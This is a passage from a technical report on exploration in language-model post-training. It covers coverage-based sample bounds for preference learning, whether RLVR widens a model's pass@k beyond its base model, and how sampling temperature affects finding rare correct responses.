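| 1 million | 40,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 million |
| 100 million | 40,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 300 million |

As the coverage coefficient grows, the number of samples rises in proportion, but the number of labels stays the same. In the worst case, the number of labels Online DPO needs also rises in proportion to the coefficient. It might need fewer than 40,000 labels in the first row but would need far more than that in the last.

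The sampling figures are far too large to be practical. Foster and colleagues describe SpannerSampling as matching their lower bound, but it matches only in how the number of samples depends on the coverage coefficient. In this example, the other factors multiply that coefficient by 640 billion. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or a tighter proof could reduce these factors, and they didn't test SpannerSampling on a language model.

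When ε is smaller than β, SpannerSampling's label bound improves on XPO's. It grows like 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε², for the same reason that greedy sampling has low regret under a KL penalty. At β = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, the formulas give 400,000 labels for SpannerSampling and 4 million for XPO.

These bounds assume that the judge gives each response a numerical reward. This suits a program that checks proofs, but a person usually picks the better of two responses. SpannerSampling can use these comparisons if it replaces the least-squares fit with a DPO-style loss, but the number of labels then grows exponentially with R_max, as it does for XPO.

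The algorithm also needs a value for C_cov to set its rejection threshold, and developers don't normally know the true value. They could use the upper limit exp(R_max/β), but at β = 0.05 this limit is 485 million, even if the true coefficient is 1,000.

The theory assumes fixed features, which is its biggest difference from real models. Training a whole network changes its internal representations, so a pair that looked redundant at first might later be informative. Foster and colleagues expect their method to extend fairly easily to policy classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but they are less sure how to handle transformers, the networks behind current language models.

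### Why a better training objective is not enough

XPO explores by changing the loss and sampling from the resulting policy. Foster and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture about computation, no method of this type can match SpannerSampling in general, whatever loss it uses.

An algorithm is called proper if every response it sends for a reward is drawn directly from some policy π_θ in the class. Online DPO, XPO, SELM and VPO are all proper. SpannerSampling is not, because it discards most of its draws unlabelled and its truncated policies lie outside the class. A system that generates sixteen candidates and labels only the two most informative isn't proper either, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

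The conjecture is the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that some logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, even for programs that can make random guesses. If it is true, no proper algorithm can meet both of the following limits on every problem:

- The number of labels grows only polynomially in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ.
- The number of samples and the running time grow only polynomially in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

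The time limit lets an algorithm run as long as the worst possible coverage requires, because the coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β) when R_max = 1. SpannerSampling stays within both limits.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called Max-k-DNF into an exploration problem. Each clause of the puzzle requires particular values for k variables, such as "A is true, B is false and C is true", and the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Responses stand for clauses, and the weights θ stand for a choice of values. The construction makes π_θ almost always write a useless null response unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses. A proper algorithm therefore has to come close to solving the puzzle before it is likely to get a useful reward. It can't avoid this by drawing a huge number of responses and labelling the few that aren't null, because that would make it improper.

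In particular, no efficient program can run XPO the way its label bound requires on every problem of this kind. This is again a worst-case result, and developers routinely train networks on objectives that are hard to minimise in theory, often with good enough results from gradient descent. Foster and colleagues also leave open whether a training objective could make exploration efficient with a different kind of policy, such as one derived from a penalty other than KL.

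### Exploring token by token

Small changes in probability at each token can multiply into a very large change in the probability of a whole response. If the best policy makes each token of a 30-token response twice as likely as the base model does, it makes the whole response 2³⁰ times as likely, or about a billion times. An algorithm that works with whole responses might need a billion samples to find it.

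Foster and colleagues measure this smaller difference with a token-level coverage coefficient:

C_cond = largest value of π*_β(next token | text so far) / π_ref(next token | text so far)

The maximum is over all prompts, positions and tokens, and it is 2 in the example. A version of SpannerSampling called MTSS, which explores at every step, provably needs a number of samples polynomial in C_cond instead of C_cov. The number of labels is polynomial in d, the response length and the required accuracy. MTSS still uses rewards only for complete responses.

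The algorithm works backwards from the last token to the first. At each position, it collects a small set of informative partial responses and uses them to fit the weights for the next token. It must therefore be able to return to a partial response and continue it in different ways. This is easy with a language model, which can take any partial response as input and generate the next token.

The improvement depends on a strong assumption about the best policy. For any model and reward, the best policy chooses the next token a with probability proportional to

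π_ref(a | text so far) · exp(Q/β)

where exp(Q/β) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model might finish the response after a. Q therefore measures how promising a partial response is. MTSS assumes that a weighted sum of the partial response's features gives Q, apart from a constant that is the same for every possible next token. This doesn't follow from the reward of the complete response being a weighted sum of features, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is generally not linear.

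A combination lock shows how much the assumption helps. Suppose a response consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, only one sequence earns a reward, and the base model makes each choice at random. Finding that sequence by sampling whole responses would take about a billion attempts. If one feature of a partial response is 1 while every choice so far is right and 0 after the first mistake, it takes only about 60 draws, two per choice. If the features don't distinguish good partial responses from bad ones, the assumption fails and the guarantee doesn't apply.

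Most tasks probably fall in between. An experienced mathematician can often tell that a half-finished proof is going well, and a model's hidden states may contain similar information, but the theorem requires the features to capture this information exactly. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and the algorithm's other polynomial factors are considerably worse than SpannerSampling's. A step can also be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof, because the bounds don't depend on the number of options at each step.

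*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) reaches conclusions consistent with these coverage results when the learner has the same access to the model. It also cites earlier work in which some otherwise intractable sequence models become learnable if the learner can sample from a chosen starting text. Rewards for intermediate steps may also help avoid the problem. According to the same paper, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu have shown that such rewards can overcome barriers a learner faces when it is rewarded only for the final outcome.

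### Choosing from all possible responses

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) also study linear softmax policies, but with preferences instead of numerical rewards. Their measure of coverage, C, compares how much the features vary under the sampling policy and under the best policy. C can be much smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities.

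Ordinary Online DPO recovers from poor coverage faster than offline training. Once a batch is large enough to contain some informative comparisons, the updated policy covers the target better, so the next batch is more informative. To reduce the error in the weights to ε, Online DPO needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the larger of C · log(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R is the maximum length of the weight vector. A learner that samples only from the base model needs C/ε² in the worst case. With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, Online DPO needs about 46,000 labels and the base-model learner needs 1 million. But even Online DPO needs a first batch of about C comparisons before it starts to improve.

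Kim and colleagues then propose a method that avoids C altogether. It uses a G-optimal design, which experimental statisticians use to spread measurements so that the largest prediction uncertainty is as small as possible. Suppose two responses have feature vectors φ of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the base model writes the second with probability 0.0001. If M is the average of φφᵀ over the responses sampled, then φᵀM⁻¹φ measures the uncertainty about each response. This uncertainty is about 1 for the common response and 10,000 for the rare one. Sampling each half the time brings both values to 2. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some distribution always brings the largest value down to d, the number of features.

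A comparison reveals only the difference between two responses, so the design must be adapted for preferences. For each prompt, the method finds a distribution over responses that keeps the uncertainty low after subtracting the average features. It then chooses how often to use each prompt. This preferential design keeps the uncertainty measure at or below d². Kim and colleagues leave open whether that bound could be reduced to a constant multiple of d.

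Training takes two rounds. In each, half the comparisons use responses from the current policy and half use responses from the design, and DPO updates the policy on the results. The first round produces a policy with good coverage, and the second uses it to learn the weights accurately. The number of labels needed is roughly proportional to dR²/ε² if rewards are bounded and ε is small. It doesn't depend on C, or on how little the features vary under the best policy.

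Computing the design, however, requires the features of every possible response to every prompt. Standard optimisation methods can compute it quickly for a short list of responses, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of just 20 tokens. The method also has to solve a separate problem for each prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether it can avoid this. They tested Online DPO and related methods on language models, but not the preferential design.

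The method doesn't contradict Theorem 2.1, because it starts with information that a learner would otherwise have to get from the sampling oracle. In the hidden-response problem, someone who could see every response's features would immediately notice that only one had nonzero features. The design would include that response often, and a few labels would show that it was good. A learner with the weak oracle would need about 22,000 draws just to see it.

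SpannerSampling can be seen as a substitute for such a design when nobody can list all the responses. Foster and colleagues say that covering every direction would take too much computation, so their spanner covers only the directions that the best policy is likely to use. One could similarly make the preferential design practical by computing it over a large pool of samples from the base model. But getting a rare response into the pool would again take as many draws as the base model's coverage requires.

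## Does repeated training on its own samples take a model beyond its base?

Selecting among N samples can make a response at most N times as probable in one round, but the next round samples from the improved model. The gains can multiply, so a response that the base model almost never writes could become common within a few rounds. In experiments, though, training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts, and often leaves it unable to solve some of the hardest ones.

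### Compounding over rounds

Suppose the best response to a prompt has probability 0.00001, and each round trains the policy to reproduce exactly the output of best-of-16 selection under a perfect reward. Four rounds can multiply the probability by at most 16⁴, or 65,536, which gives an upper limit of about 0.66. The exact figure is lower because some pools contain the response more than once:

| Rounds completed | Probability of the response |
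|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.016% |
| 2 | 0.26% |
| 3 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 5 | over 99.9% |

After m perfect rounds of best-of-16 training, the model produces the response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(16^m), where p is the base model's probability of producing it. This is also the chance of finding the response at least once in 16^m draws from the base model. Four perfect rounds of best-of-16 therefore produce the same policy as one round of best-of-65,536.

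Perfect learning is a strong assumption, because a real training set contains a limited number of pools. With 1,000 pools for this prompt in the first round, there is only a 15 percent chance that the response appears in any of them, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 19,000 pools. If the response appears and the policy learns from it, a 95 percent chance takes only about 1,200 pools in the second round and about 73 in the third, but compounding doesn't reduce the number needed for the first appearance. If the response doesn't appear, training raises the probability of other responses, and the rare one will probably become even rarer.

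A KL penalty can also stop the compounding. If every round measures the penalty from the original base model, further rounds don't change the best policy. If each round instead takes the latest policy as its new reference, m rounds lead to

π_m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(m · r(y)/β)

which is the best policy for a penalty of β/m. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, one round raises a response of probability 0.00001 to 18 percent, and a second round with a new reference raises it above 99.9 percent.

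### Success on one prompt can help with another

These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and the base model takes each with probability 0.02. It writes the whole proof about eight times in a million. Other problems may need only one of these steps, so their pools will often contain a success. If training on those problems raises the probability of each step to 0.5, the probability of the whole proof rises to 12.5 percent, even though no pool has contained that proof.

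The N-fold limit still holds for the samples drawn on any one prompt, but it doesn't limit how much training on other prompts can change the policy on that one. This transfer can also do harm, because a habit that works on most training problems, such as starting to calculate immediately, may displace the rare approach that a harder problem needs.

### Why the evidence comes from mathematics and code

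To see whether training has widened a model's range, researchers need to sample hundreds or thousands of responses per prompt and recognise the good ones. A program can recognise them when a maths problem has a known answer or code must pass a set of tests. Most of the experiments therefore use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which such a program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.

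The usual measure is pass@k. If c of n sampled responses to a problem are correct, the standard estimate of the chance that k of them include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 2 correct responses among 256, for example, the estimate for k = 16 is 12 percent. Averaged over problems, pass@k estimates how much of a problem set lies within the model's effective support at k samples.

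A model that fails to solve a problem in 256 samples might well solve it in a second batch. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Answers in the AIME competition, which appears in nearly all these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get 23 percent of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts per problem, 64 percent in 1,024 and over 99.9 percent in 8,192. With many samples per problem, a model with more varied wrong answers can get credit for problems it didn't solve.

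Some of what these experiments show should carry over to human preferences. The sampling arithmetic and compounding work the same way, and shared parameters can spread a preferred quality from one prompt to another.

However, a person can say which of two poor essays is better, whereas a 0-or-1 reward can't rank responses to a maths problem when all of them are wrong. Preference training may therefore improve a policy in steps towards a response it has never sampled. But it relies on a learned reward model, whose errors can compound along with the real improvements. There is also no simple equivalent of pass@k for essays, because people would have to judge thousands of responses to each prompt and agree on what counts as success.

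### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that the base model limits what training can achieve. They compared published RLVR models with their base models, including Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion. They tested maths on six problem sets, with between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On a set of science and maths questions called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem. Tests on code and on maths problems with pictures gave similar results.

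The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, both models solved the same 19, the starting model alone solved four more, and the trained model alone solved one more.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time, 24 had at least one response with valid reasoning. On a filtered set of AIME problems, five out of six did, after they excluded one ambiguous case. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the AIME sample is very small.

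They also trained the seven-billion-parameter model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty. On 821 similar test problems, the results were:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The early difference at k = 256 is too small to mean much. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three ended slightly above the base model on this test, and all six ended slightly above it on MATH500, an easier set. The decline by step 450 is stronger evidence, and it shows that longer training with the same recipe can narrow the range.

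The trained models are unlikely to catch up at larger k, since the base models' curves were rising faster where they crossed. The pattern was the same on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, which the base models had less opportunity to memorise. This is some evidence that their advantage doesn't come from having memorised solutions to the older test problems. A more serious concern is that the main maths models trained on grade-school and MATH problems, many of which their base models could already solve, so they had little practice with problems at the limit of their ability.

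Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, because the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. They tested this on only two AIME problems. Their evidence supports the claim that these training runs added little within a few hundred samples, but it doesn't show that the base model is an upper bound for every method that trains a model on its own samples.

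### What the support theorem assumes

*The Invisible Leash?* tries to prove such a bound. Its support-preservation theorem is that RLVR on the current policy's own samples can't find a correct response to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero. Such a response is never sampled, so it is never rewarded and no update can reinforce it. The trained model's pass@k therefore can't exceed the base model's in the limit as k goes to infinity.

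The theorem has almost no practical force, because a softmax with finite scores gives every response a positive probability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version for responses that are merely rare. In this report's notation, with rewards of 0 or 1, the new policy's probability for a response below the rarity threshold τ is at most

γ + (1 − γ) · exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ))

Here δ limits the KL divergence between the previous policy and the base model, and γ is the share of probability that the update gives to deliberate exploration.

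Wu and colleagues conclude that this probability stays negligible under typical settings, but their conclusion requires a very small δ and a fairly large β. With β = 1, γ = 0, τ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the bound allows the rare response's probability to reach 27 percent, and best-of-16 alone can produce a divergence of up to 1.84. With β = 0.1 and the same γ and τ, the bound exceeds 1 even if δ is zero, so it does not limit the probability at all. The theorem therefore does not rule out a great deal of discovery in ordinary training.

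The same paper derives the policy that RLVR would reach with no KL penalty and perfect optimisation. This policy is the base model restricted to correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. On its first attempt, it would solve every problem that the base model can ever solve. Ideal training would therefore lose no problems at any k, so the losses Yue and colleagues measured must come from the limits of real training, such as small samples and shared parameters.

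### Tests of prolonged training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that training for longer, with measures to keep responses varied, gives gains more time to compound and transfer. Their method, ProRL, is a version of GRPO that skips uninformative prompts, adds a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference policy, which lets the gains compound.

Wu and colleagues tested a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters against its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On five maths sets, average accuracy with one sample rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent. They then drew 8,192 samples for each problem in six maths sets and 2,048 in five other sets, which covered factual questions, science, logic, code and language. The number of problems that each model solved at least once was:

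| Problems | Both models | Base model only | Trained model only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, six sets | 1,349 | 59 | 3 | 136 |
| Other subjects, five sets | 854 | 76 | 23 | 450 |

In maths, losses outnumber gains by about 20 to 1, far too large a gap for chance alone to explain. The starting model may have solved some of the lost problems by guessing, since its final answers were more varied than the trained model's and 8,192 attempts are enough for random guessing to succeed on almost any AIME problem. But only six of the 59 losses were on AIME problems, and most were on Minerva and OlympiadBench, whose answers are usually harder to guess.

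The results were quite different on some puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The trained model solved nearly all the puzzles of one graph-colouring type and nearly all those that involve finding the rule behind a row of coloured cells. The base model did poorly on both, even with thousands of samples (the largest budget was 16,384). On other puzzles, including one about counting animals' legs, the trained model could no longer find some solutions that the base model could.

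The graph-colouring result is good evidence that training on a model's own samples can greatly extend its effective support. A modestly larger k would not close the gap, and memorised answers are an unlikely explanation because a program can generate new puzzles for every test. However, Wu and colleagues concentrated on puzzles that ProRL's developers had identified as hard for the base model, so these gains don't show what happens on a typical task. Some of the improvement could also come from learning the required answer format, which would be useful but not a new way of reasoning.

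Wu and colleagues suggest that even the three newly solved maths problems came from the base model's rare responses, not from outside its range. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens of a text. The trained model's responses to these problems had a perplexity of 1.52 under the base model and 1.32 under the trained one. Over 6,700 tokens, roughly the trained model's average response length on that set, this difference makes the exact text about 10⁴¹⁰ times less probable under the base model. But the base model might have solved the problems with different wording, so this difference doesn't prove that the solutions were new either.

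### How small groups lose rare correct answers

When every response in a GRPO group is wrong, none scores above the group's average, so the prompt adds nothing to the update. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. Training on other prompts still changes the shared parameters, and may make the rare correct answer disappear before any group includes it.

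In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026), Zhou calls this result "pass@k inversion", meaning that the trained model does better than its base with one sample but worse with many. The paper divides prompts by how often the base model solves them: above 60 percent of the time for "solved easy" prompts, 10 to 60 percent for "reachable" prompts, and about 0.2 to 10 percent for "boundary" prompts. Prompts below that are "out of reach" at 256 samples. Zhou predicts that the losses will fall mainly on boundary prompts, because nearly every group of samples for an easy prompt includes a correct response, and the base model almost never solves out-of-reach prompts to begin with.

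The reported results fit this prediction. After GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 on boundary prompts fell by an average of 39 points over three runs. A modified method first drew eight responses from the frozen base model. If none was correct, it replaced the usual reward update for that prompt with a penalty for moving away from the base model. With this method, pass@256 on boundary prompts rose by about 2 points.

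These numbers need independent confirmation. The paper reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved, but only 201 such prompts across the full set, which is impossible if both figures count the same thing. The main results for one GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal at k = 1 and k = 256 on two test sets, although the two papers describe different batch sizes and training lengths. Zhou's explanation is plausible without these figures, but the figures can't count as a separate replication.

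Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied a related failure in which the group does contain correct answers, but only the common ones. Let μ be the probability of any correct response and τ the probability of a rare kind of correct response. The chance that a group of N produces an update but contains none of the rare kind is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The two subtracted terms exclude groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since neither kind produces an update. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, this chance is 49 percent for groups of two, 92 percent for groups of eight, 72 percent for groups of 32 and 28 percent for groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update and large groups often include the rare answer, so the risk is greatest at intermediate sizes.

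When Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes, the averages over six maths sets followed this pattern:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO multiplies each update by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with seven correct responses out of eight has about 35 percent of its normal influence, while a group with one correct response keeps about 94 percent. This weighting raised average pass@256 in maths in all nine combinations of model and training algorithm. It can't help when every response in a group is wrong, because the update is still zero.

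Training with groups of two beat the base model at k = 256, as did several other methods in the same paper. The best of them, a different algorithm with the same weighting, reached 76.8 percent. These results contradict the idea that base models always score higher at large k, though the base model might catch up with a few hundred more samples. The gains were also limited to maths. On three test sets from other subjects, the base model averaged 70.7 percent at k = 256, and every trained version for which Plyusov and colleagues report this average scored lower.

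A maze experiment in the same paper shows that the losses don't depend on a prompt having several correct answers. Each maze had just one accepted sequence of moves, so lower coverage must come from failing on more mazes. Across six group sizes, GRPO's final pass@256 was between 67 and 77 percent, while F-GRPO's with γ = 0.5 was between 76 and 97 percent.

### A curriculum with some outside help

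If a model learns nothing from problems on which every sample fails, training can begin with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly in 0.4 percent of its samples. Only about 3 percent of groups of eight samples will include a correct answer. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 5 percent, about a third of the groups will include one, and GRPO can train the model on the problem directly.

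Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, turned this idea into a three-round procedure. Each round first measures how many samples the current model needs to solve each training problem, up to 256. It then trains the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit. Finally, it runs GRPO on problems from a difficulty range that still includes enough solvable ones.

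The experiments covered five models of seven or eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and curriculum training solved 226 of these. The totals imply that it also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved. Simply drawing a second batch of samples from the base models should produce about as many losses as gains, so chance alone can't explain the improvement.

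The base model could probably match much of this gain if it were sampled more times. The curriculum raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 40 to 52 percent, but Yue and colleagues' untrained model of the same name solved 77 percent of those problems with more samples. Some of the base scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 10 percent of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, which is worse than the expected result of guessing numbers at random that many times. Perhaps many of its responses were cut off at the length limit or gave answers in a form the checker couldn't read. Training that corrected such problems would raise pass@256 without teaching the model new mathematics.

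The detailed counts are another reason for doubt. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply about 53 unsolved problems before training, but the problem-by-problem comparison starts from 86. Averaging the three test sets equally also gives each 30-problem AIME set as much weight as all 500 problems in MATH500, where the average gain was 5.5 points.

Contamination is harder to assess, because the base models may have seen some of the test problems, or close variants, before this training began. Even without contamination, this isn't a test of training on a model's own samples alone, because the training also uses the teacher's solutions. The main comparison changes the order of problems and adds these solutions at the same time, so it can't show how much a curriculum would achieve without a teacher.

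### A few decisions the base model would not make

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied which of a trained model's token choices produce its gains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then ran the base and trained models on the same text. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

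A hybrid of the two models, with the trained model supplying only about 4 percent of the tokens, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1. Accuracy was 10.0 percent for the base model, 19.3 percent for the trained model, and 18.4 percent for the hybrid. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5 percent, so the benefit depended on choosing the right tokens in the right places.

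Four percent of a typical hybrid response is about 250 tokens. If the base model would have made each of those choices half the time, it would make all 250 about once in 10⁷⁵ responses. But the base model can reach correct answers by many other routes, as its results with more samples show:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
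| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

In a separate, larger run, the trained model's advantage disappeared at k = 256, as Yue and colleagues found with other models. The base model gained 9 points when k doubled from 128 to 256, while the trained model gained only 4, so the base model would probably lead at 512. The hybrid solved significantly more problems than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval: −0.3 to 10.7 points). The ordering at k = 256 was the same for an eight-billion-parameter model.

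The trained model's own pass@256 may therefore understate the usefulness of some choices learned in training, if another sampler can combine them with the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the hybrid finds solutions the base model can't. The hybrid also runs both models at every token, so it needs more computation for the same number of attempts.

A curriculum can't explain the result, because the main run used ordinary GRPO. Overlap with the training set is also an unlikely cause of the hybrid's lead. Zhang and colleagues removed training problems that duplicated AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, and the hybrid outperformed the trained model at k = 256 on problems from both those years and the later two. The base model could still have seen some of these problems before.

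## Does raising the temperature widen the space?

Researchers can also leave a model unchanged and sample from it differently. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. This makes some rare responses easier to find but others much harder, because a long response also needs many ordinary tokens, and a higher temperature makes those less likely.

### How temperature changes a response's probability

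The temperature, τ, divides every token's score before the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. As τ approaches zero, it always takes the most probable token, and as τ grows, the probabilities become more even. Doubling the temperature replaces the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities with its square root, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1. The same network scores the tokens at every temperature, so raising τ adds no knowledge. It also doesn't change the tokens' ranking, so top-5 sampling excludes the same tokens at each step however high the temperature is.

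Suppose the model has two options at every step, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A wanted response needs the improbable option once and then the common option n times. Its probability is

r / (1 + r)^(n+1), where r = 99^(−1/τ)

This is largest when r = 1/n, so the best temperature falls as the response gets longer:

| Common tokens needed | τ = 0.67 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | Best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
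| 10 | 0.10% | 0.90% | 3.5% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.0006% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.00004% | effectively 0 | 0.67 |

For a response with 10 common tokens and one unusual choice, raising τ from 1 to 2 cuts the number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of success from about 330 to 84. With 100 common tokens, the same change increases the number from about 820 to 470,000. The higher temperature makes the unusual choice nine times as likely, but it also raises the chance of error at each common token from 1 to 9 percent. Lowering the temperature makes the longest response easier to find.

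### The many unsuitable tokens

A real vocabulary contains around 100,000 tokens, most of them unsuitable at any given point. Suppose the most probable token has probability 0.9, ten good alternatives share 0.09, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally:

| τ | Most probable token | Ten good alternatives | 100,000 unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 16% | 12% |
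| 1.5 | 26% | 12% | 61% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

As the temperature rises, the alternatives gain a little probability at first, then lose it to tokens that each have a negligible chance of being picked. Real models spread the last 1 percent less evenly, which weakens the effect. But Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found the same basic pattern in 14 language models, with a few tokens holding most of the probability and a long tail that mixes valid and invalid tokens.

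They also proved that raising the temperature trades validity for diversity even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. They measured diversity as the effective number of valid responses a model writes, divided by the number that exist. If probabilities fall geometrically with rank and nearly all the output must be valid, this fraction is at most about 2^(−m), where m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. With 20 such positions, the limit is about one in a million.

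In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried extreme temperatures on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They counted the effective number of different responses among 128, ignoring any whose quality fell below 95 percent of the ordinary average. On open-ended chat prompts, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 and sampling only from the 20 most probable tokens increased this number from 2.4 to 3.5. On story prompts, it fell from 5.3 to 0.4 because hardly any stories were good enough to count.

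### One temperature or several

The best temperature differs between questions, so spreading the samples over several temperatures might help. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested this with four Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters on maths, code and social reasoning. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one sample at zero. Together, these samples solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more of the questions than 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6.

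Most of this comparison gives the mixture of temperatures twelve times as many samples as the single temperature. A fairer check used the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and excluded correct answers that a GPT-5 judge traced to invalid reasoning. At one temperature, the four-billion-parameter model solved no more problems with 13,312 samples per problem than with 1,024. Spreading the same number of samples over several temperatures solved two more. The difference on those two problems is probably real, since 13,312 failures imply a success rate below about 0.023 percent at the single temperature.

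Other differences between temperatures may be due to chance. The model solved an AIME problem about counting the zeros of a nested sine function in two of 1,024 samples at τ = 0.7 and in none at τ = 0.9. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe present this as a problem the model can solve only at some temperatures. But if the true success rate were 1 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 samples would contain no correct answers 37 percent of the time and two or more 26 percent of the time.

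In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) set out to explain why most developers still use a single temperature. They tested four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on programming problems, maths problems and multiple-choice questions about what characters believe. They tried at least 16 temperatures on each question, and sometimes as many as 38, with 0.075 the lowest and 4.2 the highest. At each temperature they usually drew 1,500 responses.

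The chance of success nearly always had a single peak, as in the two-option example. At τ = 0 a model gives the same answer every time, so it either always succeeds or always fails. If it always succeeds, its chance of success declines as the temperature rises, whereas if it always fails, the chance climbs from zero to a maximum and then declines.

Orly and colleagues then calculated the best possible division of k samples among temperatures. This division beat each fixed temperature by about 10 percent for at least some values of k, but its advantage over a single temperature chosen for each k was much smaller. An even spread over temperatures did only slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable choice when tuning is impractical. *CarBoN* (2025) also supports tuning the temperature to the number of samples, since larger numbers favoured higher temperatures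 in its experiments.

Splitting the samples between temperatures leaves fewer at the one that works best for each question, which explains much of this result. Suppose two questions each have a 1 percent success rate at their own best temperature, almost zero at the other's, and 0.7 percent at a temperature in between. With 200 samples per question, an even split gives each question 100 useful samples and a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Using the in-between temperature for all 200 raises that chance to 75 percent. In this simple case, the split does better only if the success rate at the best temperature is more than twice the rate at the in-between one. Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar difficulty usually share temperatures that work fairly well.

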